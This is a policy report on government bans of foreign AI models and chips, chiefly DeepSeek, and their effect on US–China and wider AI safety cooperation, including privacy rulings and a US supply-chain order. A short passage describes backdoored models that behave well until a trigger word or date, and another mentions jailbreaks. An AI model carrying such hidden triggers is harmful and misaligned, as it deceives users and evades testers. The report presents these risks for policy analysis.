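# Governments that refuse foreign AI models and chips, and the effect on safety cooperation

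## What governments refuse, and what safety cooperation consists of

In October 2026 the United States published an order removing products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from its civilian agencies' computer systems. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was overstretching the idea of national security (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

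Since early 2025, governments have barred foreign AI models from official devices, excluded foreign suppliers from public purchasing and told companies not to buy foreign AI chips. Many of these governments also work with each other on the dangers of AI. People disagree about whether the refusals damage this work, and the dispute is hard to follow without definitions because "ban" and "cooperation" each cover several different things.

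### Forms of refusal

Refusal means a government's decision not to use, buy or admit a foreign AI model or chip, or its instruction to others not to. The forms run roughly from mild to strict:

| Form | Who has to comply | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nobody; officials or the public receive a warning | Everything |
| Government-device ban | Public employees on official equipment, often anyone on official networks | Private use |
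| Procurement exclusion | Public bodies, often their contractors too | Private purchase and use |
| Informal purchase guidance | Companies that depend on the government's goodwill | On paper, everything |
| Import block | Importers | Use of goods already in the country; downloads |
| Nationwide block | Everyone in the country | In practice, use of copies already downloaded |

Virginia's governor issued a typical device ban on 11 February 2025. It prohibits DeepSeek on equipment the state owns or leases and on networks it maintains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Such bans can apply to more than state employees. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes an order that also covers contractors using state equipment and anyone who connects through a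 state wireless network.

American procurement law distinguishes exclusions, which forbid agencies to buy from a supplier, from removals, which require them to replace what they already have (Mondaq, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*). Both are based on a 2018 statute that grew out of a directive against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. A standard contract clause also bars contractors from supplying prohibited products or using them in doing the work (PilieroMazza, *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*). The first order under the statute was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, so these measures aren't limited to suppliers from hostile states. They also don't cover private use, and American companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

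Informal guidance has less legal force than a procurement exclusion, often none, and a government can deny having given it. But it reaches private buyers, who usually matter far more to a supplier than ministries do. The main case is China's guidance to its technology companies about chips from the American firm Nvidia.

Import blocks suit physical goods, which pass through customs. Chan reports that the United States announced one in 2026 for new foreign-made humanoid robots. A government could treat chips the same way. But a model can arrive as a file, which customs officers can't intercept. A nationwide block on a model therefore has to work through app stores and network operators, and it stops casual users much more reliably than determined ones.

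Withholding is the reverse of refusal and happens when a supplier or its government denies foreigners a model or chip. American-led export controls keep some of the most advanced AI chips from China, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed limits on exporting certain advanced models. The most abrupt case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

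Withholding and refusal can look alike. A Chinese laboratory may lack Nvidia's newest chip because Washington forbade the sale or because Beijing discouraged the purchase, and anyone assigning blame for the effects needs to know which. Withholding can also prompt refusal. After the June episode, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

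### Hosted services and open weights

A model can reach its user in two main ways, and a given ban may make sense for only one of them.

A hosted service sends the user's text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and returns the answer. The developer can keep the text, and the law of the country where the servers are located largely decides who else may see it. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, made this the main argument against DeepSeek, citing its servers in China, its collection of users' personal details and Chinese laws that give the state wide access to company data. Johnson (2026) notes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that some of these complaints would also apply to American services.

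Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are examples. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so in practice only an organisation with powerful hardware can run it. An agency that runs such a model on its own isolated machines sends no data to China. If a domestic cloud company hosts the model instead, the agency's data go to that company, though the model is still foreign.

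Running a model locally solves the data problem, but the model itself may still be unsafe. Mullin wrote in the order that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). That could mean ordinary malicious code in the downloaded package, which security scanners can look for. It could also mean that the developer trained the model to behave well until a certain word or date triggers different behavior. This is much harder to rule out, because nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Virginia's governor also cited studies in which DeepSeek failed to block harmful requests and was vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to break its rules), and running the model locally fixes neither problem.

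Hosted and downloaded models also create different kinds of dependence on the supplier. A hosted service can disappear in a day. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it becomes outdated, and the developer's government may restrict the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states which treat Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure are exposed if Beijing changes its policy. They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

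### Accelerators and sovereignty

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do a huge number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of what training and running a large model involves. Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend are examples. Developers link thousands of them together in data centres, and a country's stock of accelerators roughly limits which models it can train and how many people it can serve.

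A state cares where its accelerators come from for several reasons. The seller's government can block the next shipment. The chip might contain functions that report on its owner or disable the chip, a fear that directly affects proposals to use chips to verify treaties. Every foreign chip a company buys is also a sale lost to a domestic chipmaker that the state may be trying to build up. Supply is also very concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

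Officials often sum up these worries as "AI sovereignty", the aim of having AI that no foreign government or company can cut off, inspect or alter. Woodward and Rogoyski note that people have used digital sovereignty to mean anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference in procurement, and they prefer to ask which capability a state controls, at which layer and at what cost. *Sovereign AI* (2025) models the choice as a planner's problem. A state adds up its weighted scores on four pillars, including data and control over models, and weighs the total against its openness to foreign models, clouds and research, measured from 0 (autarky) to 1. On either approach, a refusal gives the state some control but means giving up something else, and the state has to decide how much of each it wants.

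### The four parts of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation is joint work between states on the risks of AI. It consists of testing models, telling each other about incidents, agreeing on norms, and checking that agreements are kept. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four hazards of such work for the states that do it: it may make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

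Testing, or evaluation, means running structured trials to find out what a model can do and how it behaves when attacked or given an opportunity to misbehave. It is one of the harder things to share with a rival because, for example, a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge that no government wants to hand over.

Incident sharing means that one government tells another when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. To do this routinely, the two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident, who must tell whom, and how much they must share. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press has not reported.

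Norms range from declarations of principle to detailed technical standards. They seem relatively safe to develop with a rival, because the parties mostly write down what they all already know. But governments and companies try to shape standards to their own advantage.

Verification means confirming a claim about a system without having to trust the party that makes it, such as a claim that a data centre holds the declared number of chips or that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification, like work on norms, to be less challenging for rivals than joint testing. Actual inspections are more delicate, because a visitor who counts chips also sees the security arrangements.

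Tanner and colleagues describe most of the bodies that matter here:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the United States government and has agreements with the main American developers.
- The AI Security Institute does the same job for the United Kingdom, sometimes jointly with CAISI.
- The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links national testing bodies and has run pilot tests among them.
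- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who report each year on the evidence and declined to make policy recommendations in their first report.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese project with a planned seat in Shanghai; 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026.
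- Pax Silica is an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with 24 signatories by mid-2026.

### How refusal might do harm, and why it might not

Refusing a foreign model can make it harder for safety testers to get access to it. If a government bans a model from its own systems, its evaluators may need an exemption to test it, even when they have good reason to. A developer shut out of a market also has less reason to answer a foreign institute's questions. Open weights reduce the problem but do not remove it, because testers who want results while a model is new still depend to some extent on the developer. CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the full weights, which suggests they used the hosted service or had an early copy.

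Contact between experts could also be lost. American and Chinese researchers publish together more than any other national pair, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. When they wrote, the two governments had done much less together. They had held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. It is less clear how a rule about software on office computers would break up a research partnership. Presumably it would have to create a general suspicion that made universities and funders nervous. Bucknall and colleagues do say that American chip controls have affected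 cooperation on AI, but those controls withhold American technology from others rather than refuse foreign technology.

A government whose product is refused may also retaliate by banning something in return or walking out of talks. China first responded to the DeepSeek order by promising to protect its companies' rights, and at that point the two presidents still planned to meet in November, with AI expected on the agenda. Over time, states that refuse each other's technology may build separate institutions with different tests and definitions. The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica could be early signs of this, although neither is primarily a testing body and both grew out of a rivalry that extends beyond product bans.

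The opposing view is that states can keep trade disputes separate from talks about risk. The Cold War offers good precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, and the two later worked jointly on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. The September 2026 summit is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears, because the leaders extended a trade truce at the same meeting. The incident channel may owe more to a general improvement in relations than to any separation of subjects.

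Another view holds that refusing an insecure model is itself a safety measure. If a model leaks data or obeys harmful requests, keeping it out of government systems reduces risk whatever the diplomatic effect. This seems right, but it supports refusals based on a demonstrated flaw much more than it supports bills like those introduced in Georgia and Kansas in 2025, which would have barred all Chinese models from state devices.

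### What evidence would settle it

If refusing foreign models and chips harms safety cooperation, cooperation should decline after a refusal, and the decline should be traceable to it through events such as an institute losing its account or an official citing the ban when calling off a meeting. Meetings should continue through new bans if states keep safety cooperation separate from their decisions about foreign technology.

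Hostility between two states may cause both refusals and poor safety cooperation, since governments that distrust each other will refuse each other's products and also decline to share test results. The two would then occur together even if neither affected the other, and lifting a ban would not improve cooperation. Growing model capabilities could have the opposite effect, by giving governments more reason both to fear foreign models and to want a hotline. Refusals and safety talks might then increase together, hiding any harm that refusals do to cooperation.

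Refusals between friendly states are therefore especially informative. The American order against Acronis did not stem from general hostility, so if cooperation with Switzerland had suffered afterwards, the order itself would be the likely cause. The part of cooperation that declines also helps identify the cause. Hostility should weaken all four parts of cooperation, whereas lost access should hurt testing first and leave work on norms mostly unaffected.

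Bot Mutiny gives the DeepSeek order's original release date as 24 July 2026, and Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. On either date, Washington issued the order before it agreed to the incident channel in September and made it public only afterwards, so dating refusals by their publication would reverse the sequence.

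## Bans on DeepSeek outside the United States

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek explained*. Within days its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. The company said in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China, and governments began to restrict the service before the month was out, some twenty months before the American federal order that Chan reports became public. The measures vary a lot in legal force, and only South Korea has clearly ended one:

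| Place | Date | Measure | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (finance ministry) | 29 January 2025 | Instruction to avoid all AI tools on office devices | Confidentiality of documents | Court petition for a national ban still pending in October 2025 |
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Order to stop handling the data of people in Italy | Breaches of EU privacy law | In force in January 2026 |
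| Taiwan | Early February 2025 | Ban in government departments | Security | No known change |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Binding direction to remove DeepSeek from government systems | Data collection and foreign-government access | Still listed in August 2026 |
| South Korea (ministries) | By mid-February 2025 | Blocks on ministries' own networks | Security of data | No known change |
| South Korea (app) | 15 February 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Breaches of privacy law | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
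| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Notices urging Apple and Google to review the app | Breaches of EU privacy law | App still in German stores in January 2026 |
| Czechia | 2025 | Cybersecurity warning, then a ban in state administration | Chinese intelligence law | No known change |

### Privacy orders in Italy and Germany

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted after the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained about DeepSeek. On 28 January it asked the company what data it collected, from where and why, and gave it 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to European data protection law.

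The order that followed on 30 January, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union. The Garante found that the app was gone from the app stores but the website still worked for anyone with an account, so DeepSeek was still serving people in Italy. Most of the breaches it listed concern disclosure and accountability. DeepSeek's privacy policy existed only in English and did not give the legal ground for each use of data. The company had no representative in the EU and had not properly answered the authority's questions. It also stored data in China without, in the Garante's view, the security safeguards the law requires. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority limit or forbid data processing, and the Garante used it to bar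 DeepSeek from handling the data of anyone in Italy, with immediate effect and no exceptions.

The Garante's order sets no conditions for lifting it. It binds the two DeepSeek companies but does not require Italian network operators to block the site, so its effect depends on DeepSeek complying or on Italy enforcing penalties in China.

The Garante also temporarily banned ChatGPT, in March 2023 (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*), so its ban on DeepSeek should not be read as hostility to Chinese AI as such. It lifted the ChatGPT ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. The ban on DeepSeek was still in force in January 2026, although by then the company had added a European section to its privacy policy and appointed an EU representative.

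German authorities used the same law but had less success. Several of them opened a coordinated investigation in February 2025, and on 6 May the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps, stop transferring data to China or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform has to review such a notice but need not agree with it, and neither company removed the app.

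Christakis and Raj also see a weak point in the commissioner's legal argument, which relied on the GDPR's rules about transferring personal data out of the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has said in its guidelines that it does not count as a transfer when a foreign company collects data directly from its users, as DeepSeek does when somebody in Berlin types into its chat window. DeepSeek would still owe those users security and transparency. The Garante avoided the problem by citing the GDPR's article on security.

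### Security bans in Taiwan, Australia and Czechia

Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek's AI service in early February 2025 on security grounds, Benzinga reported, relaying Reuters.

On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek products and remove any already there, according to its *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, issued the direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which requires the heads of those bodies to comply. HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* notes that the direction covers most of the federal government, including the Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology. Foster cited an "unacceptable level of security risk", as quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from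 Australian government devices*. She was concerned that DeepSeek collects a lot of data and that a foreign government could demand it in ways that conflict with Australian law.

Australian states copied the direction, and at least two allow exemptions. The South Australian Government (2025) lets an agency use DeepSeek for a limited time when national security or regulatory work requires it. Under the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*, exempted staff must use a separate device with no access to official information, sign in with a generic email address and enter only material that is already public. The bans may therefore not keep out all safety testers. A state laboratory could probably test DeepSeek's hosted service on such a device, but it would first have to show that testing counted as regulatory or security work.

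Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, described the ban as "country agnostic". Justin Bassi of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute disputed this in Senator Paterson's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*, arguing that Chinese applications should be treated differently because Chinese law compels companies to share data with the intelligence services on demand. Bassi seems to have the stronger argument, because the stated reason for the ban depends on which government can access the data. Burke could cite Foster's 21 February direction against Kaspersky, a Russian company, but it shows only that China is not the sole country of concern.

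If he is right, though, the ban is oddly narrow, because Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also subject to Chinese law and their hosted services would raise the same worry. But the WA Government (2025) told agencies that its DeepSeek ban did not cover other AI products. In June 2026 the Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* still named only TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky, not Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. At the federal level, Home Affairs had issued no separate direction against Qwen or Kimi by August 2026.

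Australia has, however, created a quicker way to ban products from federal bodies. A direction of 22 October 2025 obliges these bodies to remove everything on a general Deny List, including products that the Department of Home Affairs adds later, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). Australia previously banned products one at a time, but the department could now ban a Chinese model by adding it to the list, without a new direction.

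Czechia's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, first issued a warning about DeepSeek, which under Czech law obliges operators of critical information infrastructure to assess the risk and take countermeasures. The government then passed a resolution banning DeepSeek in state administration. Christakis and Raj report that the agency cited China's National Intelligence Law and DeepSeek's "unverifiable handling of data". They also describe a Dutch ban for civil servants on espionage grounds, a Belgian ban that the minister called preventive, and a ban covering devices issued by the Danish parliament. Britain's response was milder. Its National Cyber Security Centre called using DeepSeek a personal choice for the public and warned that data entered into it would be subject to Chinese law, though the Department for Work and Pensions later barred its own staff from the service.

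### India's rule for every chatbot

India's finance ministry responded to the same kind of risk with a memorandum that covers AI tools from any country, including India. On 29 January 2025, its Department of Expenditure told staff to avoid AI tools and apps on office devices because they put the confidentiality of government documents at risk. It named ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. The memorandum is phrased as advice, but it says such use should be "strictly avoided", and Christakis and Raj treat it as binding on officials.

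India's rule is meant to protect confidential information, such as budget documents, whether the server is in California or Hangzhou. The Australian direction is based on the view that official data is more dangerous in the hands of some foreign governments than others. Australian officials can therefore keep using American services, but the states Australia singles out may resent it. India avoids singling out any state, but its officials lose useful tools along with risky ones.

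India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, suggested running DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers after security checks, so the government was not refusing the technology itself. In February 2025, two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court for a complete national ban. In October, the court asked the government how it planned to deal with the security and privacy risks.

### South Korea's suspension and settlement

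South Korea's foreign, defence, interior and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek on their networks before the country's privacy regulator had reached a conclusion. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), wrote to the company on 31 January 2025. It also installed a working copy of the service to examine what data the service sent and where, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*.

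DeepSeek responded differently in South Korea than in Italy. It admitted that it had not considered Korean law when it launched worldwide, appointed a local representative and, on 15 February, withdrew its app from Korean stores on the PIPC's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it (DW's *DeepSeek*, 2025). A PIPC official later said the company had suspended downloads voluntarily (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*).

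On 24 April 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users for consent, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The full text of users' prompts went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed the provider to improve security and the user interface. The PIPC replied that sending whole prompts was unnecessary for that, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

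The regulator then issued a corrective recommendation that DeepSeek find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts already transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation is not binding unless the company accepts it within ten days, in which case it has the force of a legal order and the company must report its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek had already added an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after it was removed.

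South Korea got more from DeepSeek than Italy did. Italy imposed a ban, while Korean users got better terms and their regulator got a detailed account of where the data had gone. Christakis and Raj could find no clear equivalent of the Korean training opt-out in DeepSeek's terms for European users.

The settlement had limits. DeepSeek's revised policy still allows it to send data to as many companies in China and the United States as before, though users may refuse. When downloads resumed, an official said the PIPC had not yet confirmed that DeepSeek had deleted the old prompts (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but the PIPC issued its finding that day during a competition for the best examples of proactive administration, not as a neutral audit. A privacy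 settlement also cannot change what Chinese law allows the Chinese state to demand, so the ministries had no obvious reason to lift their blocks.

It is also unclear whether other countries could repeat South Korea's result. The PIPC had fined AliExpress, a Chinese shopping platform, 1.97 billion won in 2024 and had ordered the deletion of an AI model in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. DeepSeek therefore had reason to expect consequences if it did not comply. Christakis and Raj add that South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any one European country, and that a company with fewer than 200 staff could not answer a dozen regulators at once. The Greek authority did not have a comparable reputation, but when it ordered DeepSeek on 21 May 2025 to appoint an EU representative, the company reported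 a week later that it had done so. A narrow demand that both sides can check seems to work better than a general finding of illegality.

### What the bans rest on

The privacy authorities in Italy, Germany and South Korea cited breaches of data protection law. Australia, Czechia and the Netherlands were mainly worried about espionage, and Taiwan, which cited security, probably belongs in the same group. India wanted to protect confidential documents, a concern that overlaps with both, but it did not accuse any particular state.

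Neither the Garante in its Italian order nor Foster in the Australian direction cited unsafe model behaviour, such as helping a user who asks for something dangerous. They also did not cite content control, meaning that DeepSeek shapes its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, though Christakis and Raj list it among the concerns behind the national security measures.

Few of the bans were based on a published test, and none of the main bans outside the United States were based on a test of the model's behavior. The Garante read the privacy policy and checked whether the website worked. Foster cited a "threat and risk analysis" in general terms. The PIPC carried out a technical examination of data flows, and even this limited checking was useful. South Korea's intelligence service had warned on 9 February that DeepSeek collected users' typing patterns, and the company's privacy policy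 seemed to confirm this. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written the clause before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data, and it deleted the clause. CAISI, the American testing body, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models only in the autumn of 2025, after most of these governments had acted.

The espionage risk comes from where the servers are and who can demand access to them, so a government can worry about it without running a safety test. But a ban without a test gives other countries no results to compare, and a developer cannot get it lifted by making its model safer.

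### The app and the downloaded weights

A ban on the app does not restrict the downloadable weights, and the bans did not stop DeepSeek's models from spreading. Global downloads of the models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, according to CAISI figures that Christakis and Raj cite.

A rule aimed at DeepSeek's app and website addresses the main data risk for governments, because the PIPC traced prompts leaving through DeepSeek's hosted service, and a locally run copy sends nothing back. South Australia and Victoria both exempt open-source language models that an agency runs locally with suitable precautions, provided that "the entire codebase is available for inspection". It is unclear whether DeepSeek's models meet that condition, because developers of open-weight models usually publish the parameters and the code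 for running them but withhold the training data and much of the training code.

The Italian order also does not stop others from running the model, but for a different reason. It forbids two companies from processing personal data, and they process none when somebody else runs it.

Running DeepSeek's model locally protects only against the loss of data, since the local copy keeps any hidden trigger or unsafe behaviour. Luxembourg's privacy authority was more cautious than the Australian states and in February 2025 advised people not to install DeepSeek's model files on their systems. A government that feared the model itself would have to examine the weights, which an app ban does not help it do.

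### What the regulators shared

The privacy authorities worked together but did not reach a single European position. On 12 February 2025 the European Data Protection Board broadened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement, and the Berlin commissioner agreed the notices to Apple and Google with colleagues in three other German states. Because DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, no national authority took the lead and each could act on its own. Italy banned the service, while Luxembourg and Lithuania warned their residents about it.

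South Korea was the first country to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, which made its findings available to other regulators. The PIPC said it was cooperating with privacy authorities abroad to protect data that had already left the country. It had also planned to seek DeepSeek's help through diplomatic channels with China, so in this case a restriction gave the two governments a new reason to talk. Australia's sharing is within its own government. Since February 2026, federal bodies have been required to have policies for considering whether to share their risk assessments through a central service at Home Affairs.

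The bans on DeepSeek outside the United States were almost entirely about personal data and network security. The AI safety institutes, whose job is to test models, played no visible part in the decisions, so the bans did not rely on cooperation between the institutes and gave them little reason to quarrel.

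## The United States removes DeepSeek from federal systems

American governments also began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, but for a year and a half they had no common rule. The executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia acted on their own authority, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech. Virginia's governor relied partly on studies that found the service sent data unencrypted, Digital Policy Alert reports. Each federal agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek, which the Commerce Department confirmed to reporters in 2025, Johnson notes.

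Some members of Congress wanted a single rule and introduced bills that targeted DeepSeek by name, H.R. 1121 in the House and S. 765 in the Senate. The Senate bill would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the product, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill defined the product as the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. That definition fits the app and the website, but it fits less well when an American company builds its own product on downloaded DeepSeek weights, since High Flyer doesn't provide that product.

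In December 2025 Congress passed a narrower restriction in its defence legislation. According to Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, it targets the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. Civilian agencies still had no common rule on DeepSeek.

In June 2026 American officials held off putting DeepSeek on the trade blacklist, which limits what American companies may sell to a listed firm. Listing could have hurt DeepSeek by withholding American technology from it. Soon afterwards, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued an order refusing the use of DeepSeek in federal systems, which probably harms the company very little. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public disclosure that any federal agency had been running DeepSeek's models in its working systems.

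Mullin's order carries a release date of 24 July 2026, and Chan also dates it to late July. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made it public on 19 October, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it the next day. The earlier order against Acronis also became public after a delay. It took effect on 11 July 2025, and the Director of National Intelligence published it on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

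### How a supply-chain order comes about

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the government also used against Acronis. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency committee that looks for risky suppliers. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a product or supplier to the council, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The council reviews public and non-public information and may then recommend exclusion, removal or both.

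The council can recommend an order but can't issue it. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the Director of National Intelligence decides for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense for the military. A single recommendation can therefore lead to a ban in one part of the government and not in another.

Before the decision, the Act entitles a supplier to notice of the recommendation and 30 days to respond, although the government may withhold information on national security grounds. After an order, the supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

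A recent case suggests such a petition would be hard to win. The same court upheld the Defense Department's removal of the American developer Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the result to a broad reading of the 2018 Act. If DeepSeek had no federal business to lose, it also has little commercial reason to sue.

The government gave the public more explanation for the DeepSeek order than for the first one, against Acronis. According to Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, the official Acronis listing refers only to information the government had relayed to the company. Mullin's DeepSeek order includes a footnoted summary of risks. Bot Mutiny names three of the sources: DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a House select committee report, and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure. None of the three is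 a government test of the model, although CAISI had published one in 2025.

### What agencies have to do

The order applies to 102 civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the departments of State, Justice and Agriculture. It excludes their national security systems and the systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

Agencies must stop buying anything from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and this ban extends to lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove any DeepSeek products they already have, unless they seek an exception. The removal duty matters more than it would for an ordinary supplier because DeepSeek's open models are mostly free, so a rule about purchasing alone could miss a model that an employee downloaded.

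Both duties extend beyond the app to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the order's text as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Until removal is complete, the order encourages agencies to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, log attempts to move data out and flag anything unusual.

### A contractor's copy on American servers

Suppose a software company sells the Department of Agriculture a tool that summarises grant applications. The company downloaded DeepSeek's weights, fine-tuned them (trained the model further) on its own examples, and runs the resulting model in a data centre in Ohio. Department staff open the tool in a browser, and no data go to China.

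The order almost certainly covers this tool. A fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek's weights is a very clear case of a product "developed using" DeepSeek, and the quoted wording makes no exception for American servers. The department can't buy the tool, and if it already has it, it must remove it or ask for an exception. The removal duty arguably doesn't apply to software in the contractor's data centre, because that software is not on an agency system, but the department would still have to stop buying the service.

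The standard contract clause bars the contractor from supplying or using prohibited products and requires it to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, for orders while it carries out the contract, according to PilieroMazza. The meaning of "use" is unsettled, and the National Law Review noted after the Acronis order that contractors were left to guess at it. The grant tool is an easy case. It is much less clear whether a contractor "uses" DeepSeek if the model inside the tool is American but one of the contractor's programmers asked DeepSeek to help write the code around it, or if the contractor trained its model partly on text that DeepSeek had generated.

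The department might never find out which model the tool runs on. Monitoring network traffic would catch an employee using DeepSeek's website, but this tool exchanges data only with computers in Ohio. Asking the tool would be unreliable, since fine-tuning can change its answer. An expert who had the tool's weights could compare them with the ones DeepSeek published, because a lightly fine-tuned copy would have the same architecture and very similar weights. But the contractor holds the weights, and the department would need a right to inspect them. In practice, the department would have to ask the contractor, which may not know if it rents the model from a subcontractor. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge.

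Most of the dangers that Mullin listed don't apply to this tool:

| Threat in the order | DeepSeek's own app or website | The contractor's copy in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in China, where the state can get access | Applies | Does not apply |
| Personal details and device "fingerprints" collected from users | Applies | Does not apply, though the contractor may collect its own |
| Prompts that carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Does not apply |
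| Critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | Applies to iPhone users | Does not apply |
| Malware or other vulnerabilities in the model | Applies | Applies |

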